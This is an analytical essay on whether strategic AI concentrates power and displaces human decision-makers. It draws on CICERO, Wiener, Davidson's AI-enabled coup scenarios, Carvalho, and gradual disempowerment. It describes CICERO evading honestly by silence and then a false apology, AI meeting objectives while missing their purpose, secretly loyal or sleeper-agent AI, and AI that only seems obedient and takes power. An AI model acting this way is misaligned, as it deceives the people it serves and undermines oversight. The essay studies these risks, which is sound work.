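# Whether Optimising AI for Investment, Political and Military Strategy Concentrates Power and Displaces Human Decision-Makers

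## What strategic AI is and the two claims made about it

Strategic AI is artificial intelligence that people use to decide how to gain an advantage over rivals who respond to their actions. An investment fund uses it to pick trades, a political campaign to decide which voters see which message, and a military command to decide what to strike. People often make two claims about its effects. The concentration claim is that strategic AI entrenches the power of those who control it. The displacement claim is that it takes real decisions away from people, even where people still formally approve them. Both claims predate the technology, as a Dominican friar and an American mathematician were arguing over early versions around 1950, when very few computers existed.

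Strategic AI differs from other optimisation software because it has to account for rivals. Software that routes delivery vans also looks for the best action, but no rival changes the roads to defeat it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines strategic behaviour as agents reasoning about the behaviour of other agents, which is the subject of game theory. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an agent must also work out how the other agents' actions affect its own decision.

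### An objective, a model and a rule

A strategic AI system has three parts. Its objective is a score for outcomes. Its model gives probabilities for how the world stands and for what rivals will do. Its rule picks the action with the best expected score:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{s,r}P(s)\,P(r\mid s,a)\,U(a,r,s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ a possible state of the world, $r$ a possible response by rivals and $U$ the score. For each available action, the formula multiplies the score of every combination of circumstances and responses by that combination's probability and adds the results. It then selects the action with the highest total.

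The hard part is $P(r\mid s,a)$, the forecast of how rivals will respond. Suppose one advertisement wins a campaign 10,000 votes if the other side ignores it and 2,000 if the other side answers it, while a second wins 5,000 either way. If an answer is 50% likely, the first wins an average of 6,000 votes and is the better choice. At 75%, it averages only 4,000, so the second is better. Classical game theory avoids the forecast by assuming that the opponent plays as well as possible, which here means choosing the second advertisement whatever the odds. The mathematician Norbert Wiener objected to this approach in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), pointing out that Nelson and Napoleon studied the habits of particular opponents and took risks that made sense only against them.

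The owner sets the objective, which is nearly always narrower than what the owner cares about. A fund typically chooses holdings $w$ to make expected return $E[R(w)]$ as large as possible while keeping risk $\sigma(w)$ under a ceiling. This leaves out losses to other people, such as those caused when many funds hold the same positions and sell together. A campaign maximises expected votes per dollar, a ratio that does not account for whether the message is true. If the campaign maximises its margin over the rival instead, persuading an opposing voter to stay at home counts as much as getting one of its own voters to the polls.

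A military command might maximise the number of targets it expects to disable for a given use of munitions and loss of aircraft. Civilian deaths then count only if somebody includes them as a penalty, and the command could disable more and more targets and still lose the war. Wiener put the point more harshly. He argued that a machine would have to learn from war games, because nobody can train it on real push-button wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may deliver "a nominal victory on points at the cost of every interest", national survival included.

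Adding the missing items as constraints helps only with the items somebody thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers about AI systems that found surprising solutions, many of which met the stated objective but missed its purpose. The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot that must minimise visible clutter and could do so by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

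### CICERO, a machine that planned and negotiated

Current systems rely mainly on reinforcement learning and self-play. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many repetitions shifts towards the behaviour that produces the most reward in the long run. Developers often combine this with self-play, in which the program practises against copies of itself.

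A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from vast amounts of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, on skills such as mathematics and coding.

Meta's CICERO combined the two in 2022. It is an old system now, but its parts are unusually easy to tell apart. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players run the European powers before the First World War. They bargain in private, can break their promises, and then all reveal their moves at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) explains why self-play was not enough. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can converge on a strategy that no opponent beats on average. But Diplomacy players need allies, and an earlier program trained purely by self-play did badly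 among humans because it had never learned what they expect of an ally.

CICERO therefore began with a forecast of people. It assumed that each player $i$ was trading off doing well against playing as humans usually play, and so was choosing a policy $\pi_i$ (a set of probabilities over moves) to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

The first term is the expected value of the policy against everyone else's. In the second, $\tau_i$ is an imitation of human play, given the board and the conversation so far, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the player strays from it. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the forecast stays to that imitation and the less it follows expected value. CICERO then chose the move with the highest expected value against those forecasts, less a small penalty for moves that fitted badly with what it had been telling people. This is the general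 rule given above, with the penalty as an extra term. A language model turned the plan into messages, and filters removed those that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or lowered CICERO's expected result.

Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Nobody had told them they were facing a machine, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed.

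Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system, told Dharna and colleagues that CICERO generally did not lie. When it was about to attack someone, every honest message it could send would have hurt its chances, so the filter rejected them all and the victim received nothing. A turn later it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and people often accepted the excuse. Zijlstra guesses that it had picked up the phrase from human games, where it tends to follow a silence. The evasion therefore resulted from combining a component that wrote honest messages with a filter that rejected disadvantageous ones.

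CICERO planned its dialogue around the current turn only and did not model how a relationship might develop over a game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites later research that credits CICERO's success mainly to better strategy and much less to its conversation.

It also needed a planner built for a single game, which general-purpose models do not. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new betting games with hidden cards, so that no model could have memorised them, and ran more than 40,000 matches between 12 language models. On 27 games with a known mathematical solution, the frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) did as well as perfect play would guarantee. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips a game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games. Reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve results, but each match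 was a single deal, so the models had no past behaviour to study. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) gave models earlier moves to study by having them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray. In nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves, the models reasoned about the opponent's likely strategy, and that reasoning affected what they played.

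### How much the person still decides

The same software can leave a person with nearly all of a decision or almost none of it. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies forecasts and analysis | Frames the options and chooses |
| Recommendation with human approval | Proposes an action and waits | Approves or rejects each action |
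| Supervised action | Acts | Watches, and can step in |
| Unsupervised action | Acts | Sets the objective beforehand and sees the results afterwards |

A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is software that gathers information and recommends actions for a person to approve. A system has a human in the loop if no action happens until a person approves it. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each one, so it belongs in the lower half of the table, along with AI trading programs that place their own orders.

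Practice can drift away from these formal arrangements. The best-known cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An officer who has to clear 80 recommendations in an hour has 45 seconds for each. If the officer approves all 80 and could not give a reason for any of them, the approval is only a formality. Supervised action has its own weakness. Wiener pointed out in 1960 that a machine can finish its task before its supervisor understands what it is doing. A stop button is then of little use, because the supervisor does not know when to press it.

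Trust can also shift who makes a decision without any change in the rules. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, builds a mathematical model of a firm in which a strategist announces a few choices and managers decide whether to fit their own choices around them. In the model, a more credible strategist needs less formal authority. Gans presents the paper as a thought experiment and assumes that AI will be strongest where data is rich. Still, if the result holds, an AI system that officially only advises could steer an organisation because everyone expects it to be right.

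### Power, and what each claim asserts

Power here means the ability to get results despite the resistance of others, a definition close to the sociologist Max Weber's. Nobody can measure it directly, but researchers can track several things that go with it, namely who holds wealth and whether they keep it, who holds office and for how long, and who commands soldiers, police and weapons.

The last is the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. It is the hardest to count and may matter most for AI. A ruler who needs only a few hundred technicians to carry out orders faces far fewer possible refusals than one who needs 100,000 soldiers and clerks.

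The concentration claim holds only if some people gain a lasting advantage over others. If two political parties both double the effect of their advertising, neither gains an advantage over the other, although both may gain power relative to voters.

The displacement claim is about who actually makes decisions. Displacement can happen without concentration, as when thousands of separate firms each let software set their prices, and power can become concentrated while a ruler still makes the decisions. Both happen when a leader replaces officials with machines, because the officials lose their say and the leader no longer needs their consent. The strongest form of the displacement claim is that even the machines' owners stop making the decisions.

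Delegating a task to AI does not by itself show that human decision-makers have been displaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) addresses permanent, worldwide loss of control, and treats harmful human use as a separate path from the gradual loss of human agency. It notes that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. We can also test for displacement at smaller scales by asking whether the people who handed over a decision could take it back.

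### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

In October 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Two months later Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian, reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner" (governing machine). In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the review among the first responses to *Cybernetics* in the general press.

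In the French text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle argued that machines could gather data on production, markets and opinion and forecast how people would react. He saw politics as similar to a game in the mathematical sense, though with incomplete rules and many players. In his view, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player on every front and the only one coordinating all the others. It could then, without violence, leave everyone else a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

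Dubarle saw a serious obstacle, because people change the rules of the human game as they react to it. The Gallup poll had just failed to foresee Harry Truman's election. He thought only two conditions could make the forecasts stable. Either most players stay unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or people willingly leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. In both cases a few people decide for the rest, which is an early form of the concentration claim. By 1950, Triclot recounts, Dubarle had become less enthusiastic about the idea, writing that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

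Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The revised edition argues that the governing machine is far too crude to take control by itself. Wiener worried instead that a person or group would use such machines "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". This did not require a single great computer, since a group of officials mechanically following a technique such as game theory would have the same effect. Government agencies were already applying game theory to military purposes. Wiener also expected people to accept machine-made decisions "without too much inquiry as to the motives and principles behind these", an early description of automation bias.

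The reassuring part of this reply, unlike its warning about the machines' users, depended on the machines staying crude. By 1960 Wiener had given up much of that reassurance. After 10 to 20 hours of play, draughts programs that learned from their own games could beat the people who had written them, and Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them. Wiener compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two conflict, and Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have directed the actions of less intelligent Roman masters.

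## The argument that strategic AI concentrates power

The modern argument that AI concentrates power is that it could free rulers and executives from needing soldiers, officials and staff, who can refuse orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators rely on others, which spreads power through society. They cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, so refusal does not always stop an order, but it can make the order public and politically damaging to whoever gave it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow a dictator.

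### How much cooperation a coup needs

In a military coup, soldiers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though coups have rarely happened in stable democracies. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup from start to finish.

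Davidson's account of military coups comes from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. No officer wants to fight fellow soldiers or end up on the losing side, so what each one does depends on what the others seem likely to do. Suppose every officer dislikes the plotters but will go along with them if more than half of the other officers appear to be doing so. The coup fails if they all expect loyalty to the government and succeeds if they all expect the others to give in, even though their opinions of the plotters are the same in both cases. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects.

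A small part of an army can win this way, but governing afterwards takes more people. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back. AI could matter at both stages by replacing soldiers who might refuse to take part and civilians whose refusal to work would make the country ungovernable.

### Three ways AI could make consent unnecessary

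Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. In April 2025 they judged this to be far beyond the systems of the time, but possible within five or ten years. They also expect such AI to be plentiful. They take an estimate that the largest AI company could have computers performing $10^{23}$ operations a second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, the number of copies that the company could run would lie between

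$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}}=1\text{ million}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}}=10\text{ billion}$$

Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as an average American worker, so together the copies could do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, so the range runs from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size. The claim that one company could out-research the rest of the world therefore holds only if the true figure is well above the bottom of the range. The authors think the upper end is more plausible, but the calculation relies on very uncertain estimates of the brain.

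The first danger they describe is a workforce of AI systems loyal to whoever leads an institution, which can arise without a plot. In their military example, the armed forces hurry to replace soldiers with robots as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

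Davidson told AXRP that existing drones do not check whether an order is legal, so a government could present obedient robots as normal practice. Davidson thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the military, but is not confident its wording would rule out a robot army loyal to the president. A better rule is also difficult to write, because "follow the law" gives a machine little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is.

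The second danger is a hidden loyalty, a disposition that someone secretly builds into an AI system so that it serves a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to do this. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the chief executive would tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would help to pass the loyalty on to its successors and hide it from the remaining staff. Eventually the company's systems would help to design military systems, and the loyalty would spread to those too.

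Some evidence supports the early part of this process. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Davidson and colleagues described AI deception as of early 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Their scenario also requires a system that works for its secret master in situations nobody had planned for, which is much more than misbehaving in response to a chosen phrase.

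In the interview, Davidson named several obstacles that make a company coup harder than a presidential one. If someone has kept a copy of the model, an investigator could find its hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Records of the training data might reveal it sooner. A general model probably would not control drones directly. A military might use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the company's model would have to help build them all so that they stayed under its control, while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws. A president can demand loyalty openly, which avoids most of these problems.

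Filan asked why arms manufacturers, which already make everything an army uses, do not stage coups. Davidson knew of no case and gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company would not need to conspire with others if its AI designed most of the weapons.

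The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people have a capability that their rivals lack. This could happen if frontier models become too expensive for most companies, a government merges the leading projects, or one company automates its research and pulls ahead. It could also happen inside a company if executives keep the best model to themselves, citing security.

How much this would help depends on how good AI becomes at politics. Davidson was impressed by a University of Zurich experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Davidson recalled that the AI had ranked among the most persuasive participants. This is weak evidence, because Davidson was speaking from memory and Filan expected the study to remain unpublished after it broke the forum's rules. Davidson expected strategic planning to develop later than coding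 or mathematics because it is harder to train. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, often for unclear reasons, whereas a card game of the sort used to test language models produces a score within minutes.

Davidson also doubted that exclusive access would be enough by itself. Its most obvious use would be working out how to get loyal systems into the army and civil service.

### A seizure of power in six steps

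Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to a coup. One has a chief executive building an army of tiny drones in automated factories, and another has a president hacking the military's robots. Their executive coup depends most directly on strategic AI:

1. A head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security.
2. The head of state gains sole access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
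3. The governing party uses it to design messages and influence campaigns, and wins elections by landslides.
4. AI systems watch the population and help the government to bring selective legal cases against its opponents.
5. The head of state uses AI to launch a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
6. With public opinion under control and few checks left, the head of state dissolves the legislature and replaces it.

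Parts of this argument have precedents. Elected leaders have dismantled checks on their own power without any AI, and some people have called for a single American AI project. Selective prosecution is also plausible. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

The landslides are much more speculative. They depend on AI persuading voters far better than existing campaigns can, and on the opposition having nothing comparable. The whole sequence is also unlikely to happen exactly as described. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening would be about 1.6%. This is only a weak objection to the broader argument, because a leader whose plan fails at one step can try something else. Davidson thinks already autocratic countries such as China and Russia face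 a very large risk, because their leaders have completed much of the process.

In a shorter scenario, most of a country's officers have come to rely on the same AI decision-support system for strategic advice. A few of them hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Singh's terms, the system serves the same purpose as the captured radio station. It might work better, since officers have reason to doubt a radio announcement by rebels but are used to trusting the system's advice. The coup requires no robot soldiers, and humans give the orders throughout.

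### Carvalho's economic route

A group could also become powerful enough not to need a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Carvalho, describes how this might happen through ordinary business and government decisions. This worst-case scenario begins with governments that badly want economic growth and fear falling behind China.

Those governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They help pay for the most advanced systems, favour a few companies over the rest and protect them from spies. The companies and the security services gradually merge into what Carvalho calls the "AI complex". Government backing lets members of the complex borrow cheaply, so they buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI.

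They can also profit from companies they do not own, through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on staff and replaces them with an AI service that costs $3 million. At first it saves $7 million a year. Once the staff have gone and the firm has reorganised its work around the service, the supplier can raise the price to $9 million, and the firm is still better off paying than hiring everyone again. If several suppliers compete, the firm can switch to another. The threat therefore depends on suppliers being few or acting together.

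Carvalho then explains how this wealth becomes political power. AI companies can spend it on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion. As workers lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls and the government needs more tax from the AI sector, which gains a say over government spending. The companies can also punish an opponent by cutting off access to their models or by quietly supplying a worse model, which the opponent would find hard to prove.

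Another part of the argument applies even without a few dominant companies. Carvalho draws on the view that European elites shared wealth and extended the vote in the 19th and 20th centuries partly because unrest threatened both their safety and industrial production. If machines do the work, strikes put less pressure on elites, who then have less reason to pay for schools, healthcare or a basic income. This extends the argument about soldiers and officials to the whole workforce. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with oil-rich states, whose governments can become less accountable because they do not need to tax their citizens.

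Carvalho takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI will be cheap, and thought this became considerably more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. If AI is cheap, small organisations could run their own systems, and a threat to cut off their access would mean little. Profits might still collect in companies that build popular services on top of the models, as they did with Google and Amazon after the internet boom of the 1990s, but that would be a milder form of concentration than the AI complex.

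Whether an early lead lasts depends partly on the shape of economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which two economies follow the same path and A is one period ahead of B. If both grow at the same constant rate, A stays ahead by the same proportion for ever. If growth itself keeps speeding up, so that the size of an economy at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$, the ratio between them is

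$$\frac{E_A(t)}{E_B(t)}=\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}}=e^{2t+1}$$

A is about 20 times larger than B at $t=1$ and about 150 times larger at $t=2$, although B follows the same path one period later. AI might cause such growth by speeding up the research that produces better AI. The example also assumes that B cannot catch up by copying A, but in practice followers often do.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* combines these arguments. The organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major world problems, fears three things that could strengthen one another: seizures of power, extreme wealth, and interference with people's ability to understand events and organise a response. It describes the economic routes to concentrated power as quite speculative and says such interference is the least studied of the three dangers.

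An invented scenario shows how they might combine. A company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. The president proposes blocking a merger that would benefit Apex. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would collapse the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Members of the public ask their own AI assistants, many of which were made by Apex or its merger partner, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could take over the council, but they do not need to.

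### From trading profits to contracts and back

In Carvalho's account, profits pay for political influence, which increases profits. Carvalho applies this to companies that sell AI, but a firm that uses AI to trade could enter the same cycle. It would spend trading profits on political influence, use that influence to win government contracts, and use the contract revenue to pay for better AI, which would increase its trading profits. The evidence for these links is uneven.

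| Link | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Profits buy influence | Carvalho cites research finding that wealthy Americans influence policy far more than the middle class or the poor | That a trading firm can turn AI profits into the same kind of influence |
| Influence wins contracts | Governments do back particular companies. Carvalho's example is Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure venture announced at the White House in January 2025 | That political spending, and not technical ability, secures the backing |
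| Contracts pay for better systems | The US Defense Department doubled its funding for AI research and development between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years | That public money decides which company leads |
| Better systems raise trading profits | A better forecast can earn money until other traders act on it | That the advantage lasts after rivals improve their own systems |

Going by Carvalho's figures, public money was probably a small part of total AI funding. The US government spent $3.33 billion on AI-related research in 2023, while private investment in AI worldwide was about $96 billion. Contracts to buy finished systems would add to the government's share, but a company did not need public research money to become a leading AI developer.

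Even if every link is real, the cycle may not run away. Let $s$ be the share of each dollar of profit that a firm spends on influence, $k$ the value of contracts that each of those dollars wins, $m$ the share of contract income that goes into better systems, and $r$ the extra trading profit from each dollar of that investment. One trip round the cycle turns a dollar of profit into

$$g=s\times k\times m\times r$$

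dollars of further profit. Suppose the firm spends 5% of its profits on influence, wins $10 of contracts for each dollar spent, puts 20% of that income into better systems and earns 50 cents for each dollar invested. Then $g$ is 0.05. The original dollar brings in another 5 cents, those 5 cents bring in a quarter of a cent, and the effect dies out. The cycle would have to be 20 times stronger to sustain itself.

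These numbers are made up, and the evidence in the table does not provide real ones. A weak cycle could still entrench a firm that is already ahead, because its rivals lose every contract it wins. But the runaway version of the argument requires $g$ to be at least 1, and examples of wealthy people getting their way in politics do not show that it is anywhere near that high.

### Objections and replies

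A coup might still need more cooperation than a plotter could get. Filan suggested to Davidson that a plotter with a third of the army should lose to an opponent with the other two thirds. Davidson replied that the majority has to know it is a majority and be willing to act. He said that 10% of military AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

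This is a good answer about taking power, although it depends on designers choosing inaction as the default, but it is less convincing about keeping power. The new ruler still needs electricity, food and tax revenue, and in Ghana the lack of wider support eventually mattered. Davidson responds that AI could replace people who will not cooperate. But that would require a largely automated economy, which could arrive much later than a partly automated army. In the meantime, the ruler would remain open to the kind of pressure that worked in Ghana.

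Filan asked why rivals, who will have AI too, would not use it to stop the plot. Under exclusive access, the answer is that their AI is worse. For a leader with a loyal robot army, Davidson answered that the government owns the robots and chooses their software, and nobody else can install their own. An opposition party with an equally capable model could get excellent legal advice, but it would have no authority to give the robots orders.

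That reply works better for presidents than for company executives, who do not already control an army. Davidson and colleagues accept that the risk is much higher if only one project is developing frontier AI. Several projects of similar ability could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours accepts that if AI speeds up AI research only slightly, no developer may be able to keep a large lead. It adds that most powerful people would lose out if a small group took over, which gives them a reason to resist as long as they can see what is happening.

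An AI system able to seize a country might not hand it to the person who asked. Davidson and colleagues agree that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable, but they see a danger in AI that only seems obedient. A leader might trust it, stage a successful coup and then lose power to it.

Filan thought this should frighten company leaders in particular. An executive who manages to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system has proved that it can conceal its aims, and should wonder whether it is concealing others. Davidson was not persuaded, because the company could have much better tests than outside auditors and could train the system to pass the auditors' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own. Davidson also expected deliberate hidden loyalties to become possible before AI could deceive its makers unaided, because a large research effort can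 achieve more than one system working alone.

Filan then pointed out that a plotter would have to rush the AI into the military before competitors' systems got there, and so would have to trust it with more power than a cautious company would. Davidson had not considered this and agreed that it gave some hope, but only to the extent that companies worry about losing control. These replies defend the claim that someone might use AI to take power better than the claim that AI would keep that person in power, because a ruler who has replaced every soldier and official with machines has no people left to rely on if the machines stop obeying.

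## The argument that human decision-makers lose control, owners included

An owner can lose control of even an obedient AI by letting it make the decisions. Competition gives owners a reason to do this. If two armies have equally good AI and one waits for an officer to approve each action, it will act later than the other. The same is true of trading firms, and of political campaigns answering each other's advertisements.

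### The delegation game

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to keep human review of their AI's decisions or leave those decisions entirely to the AI. The scores below are invented. A's score is listed first, and higher scores are better.

| | B keeps review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever country B does, country A scores more by delegating. If B keeps human review, A gets 4 instead of 3 because it acts first. If B delegates, A gets 2 instead of 1 because it is no longer the slower side. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept review. This is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither country wants machines in charge. Once both have delegated, a country that brings back review on its own falls from 2 to 1.

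The argument assumes that the benefit of acting sooner outweighs the harm from mistakes an officer would have caught. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall how serious one such mistake could have been. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and it later turned out that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

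If mistakes like that cut the score for delegating alone from 4 to 2.5, A does best by keeping review as long as it expects B to. A would then delegate only if it feared that B was about to, and reassurance might be enough to prevent that. But years of exercises may pass without a mistake that serious, so commanders could see the benefit of speed long before they see the harm it can do.

Repeated play can also keep both countries at 3. Suppose each keeps review until it catches the other delegating, and then delegates for good. Let $\delta$ be the chance that another round follows the current one, and $k$ the number of rounds before anyone discovers the cheating. The cheat gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 afterwards. A share $\delta^k$ of all the rounds a country can expect comes after the discovery, so keeping review is at least as good when

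$$3\;\geq\;4(1-\delta^k)+2\delta^k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta^k\geq\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A 50% chance of another round is enough if discovery takes one round, but the chance has to be about 93% if discovery takes ten. Political parties and trading firms that expect to compete for decades might meet that requirement, but repetition helps a country much less if it could lose a war in the first round.

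Verification would help even in a single round. Suppose inspectors have a probability $p$ of catching A before it gains anything from delegating. If they catch A, B delegates too. A's expected payoff from delegating is then $4(1-p)+2p = 4-2p$, which is no better than 3 once $p$ reaches one half. Each country also has a selfish reason to want inspections, because it scores 2 points more when its rival keeps human review, whether or not it does so itself. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that real nations might likewise insist that their adversaries keep human control of their armies, even without trusting the humans concerned, because fully autonomous forces would be more dangerous.

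Inspectors would have difficulty knowing what to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz describe two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for the behaviour of an AI system, and an army could remove the human approval step from its software after the inspectors had left. They propose research into monitoring the computing power used for military AI. Such monitoring might limit how capable the systems become, but the same computers can run them with or without human approval.

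### Strategy at machine speed

Michael Mazarr of the American research institute RAND imagines an extreme form of this competition in his chapter *AI as Strategist* (2026), which has the same title as Gans's paper on firms. Governments would be guided by AI models that mostly play against other governments' models, and strategy would become a continuous exchange of moves with people largely outside it. Leaders might be afraid to take back control because the other side's AI would keep moving while they deliberated. Their country would be the one that falls from 2 to 1 in the delegation game.

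Mazarr tested the idea with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. He gave them strategy scenarios, had them respond to one another's moves and then discussed the lessons with them. The exercises suggested that AI agents would make dozens of moves a day as they probed for an advantage. Even models whose responses acknowledged the risk of escalation could end up in a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because it comes from a few models and a small number of queries and scenarios, though larger simulated crises have also produced escalation.

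At 48 moves a day, a government would have half an hour for each. An official could approve a move in that time but could hardly consult allies or check the intelligence behind it, so approval might become a formality. But a model in an exercise only has to write text to make a move, while a real move may require ships to sail or a parliament to vote, which would slow the exchange down.

Mazarr presents all this as a radical future and suspects that leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, ever to hand over strategy completely. Military Strategy Magazine reports similar speculation that commanders could find themselves carrying out effective machine-made strategies they cannot understand. It notes that such arguments depend on language models being suitable for planning whole campaigns.

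Fear of a faster rival may also be a weaker motive than the game implies. According to Alnajar's review of the book containing Mazarr's chapter, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues from experiments and war games that fear leads to pre-emptive attack far less often than anger or overconfidence does. Attacking first is a different decision from delegating, but overconfident leaders might also delegate, and inspections would not remove their reasons for doing so.

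### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from competition to whole societies. They think people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system plans to take power.

They start from the view that these systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without people. They think the second reason matters more and is easier to overlook. Carvalho and Davidson also think AI could remove this dependence on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Without it, voters and consumers would have less to bargain with.

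Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that closely supervises its AI loses business to one that lets the AI decide, and managers who resist eventually lose out to those who do not. Companies also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, so they have fewer people who can do it. Each of these decisions can be sensible for the person who makes it.

Office-holders could lose influence in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The politicians still vote on every bill, but they might need more AI to check the advice.

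Fujimoto and Benz apply the argument to armed forces. Military leaders who compare human operators with AI will find the AI faster and possibly cheaper, and rejecting it may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more of the work, operations become too complicated for people to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether such a system would allow disobedience like Petrov's and, if not, whether anyone should build it.

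Demand for such systems already exists. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes a Pentagon memo that includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents that manage battles and automate the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). The project's existence does not establish how many of those steps a person will approve.

Kulveit and colleagues reply to the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They argue that AI companies would turn their wealth into political influence, as in Carvalho's account, and so make a joint response harder. They also doubt that checks and balances would solve the problem. For example, a government could protect people who had lost their wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but those people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no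 longer depend on their taxes.

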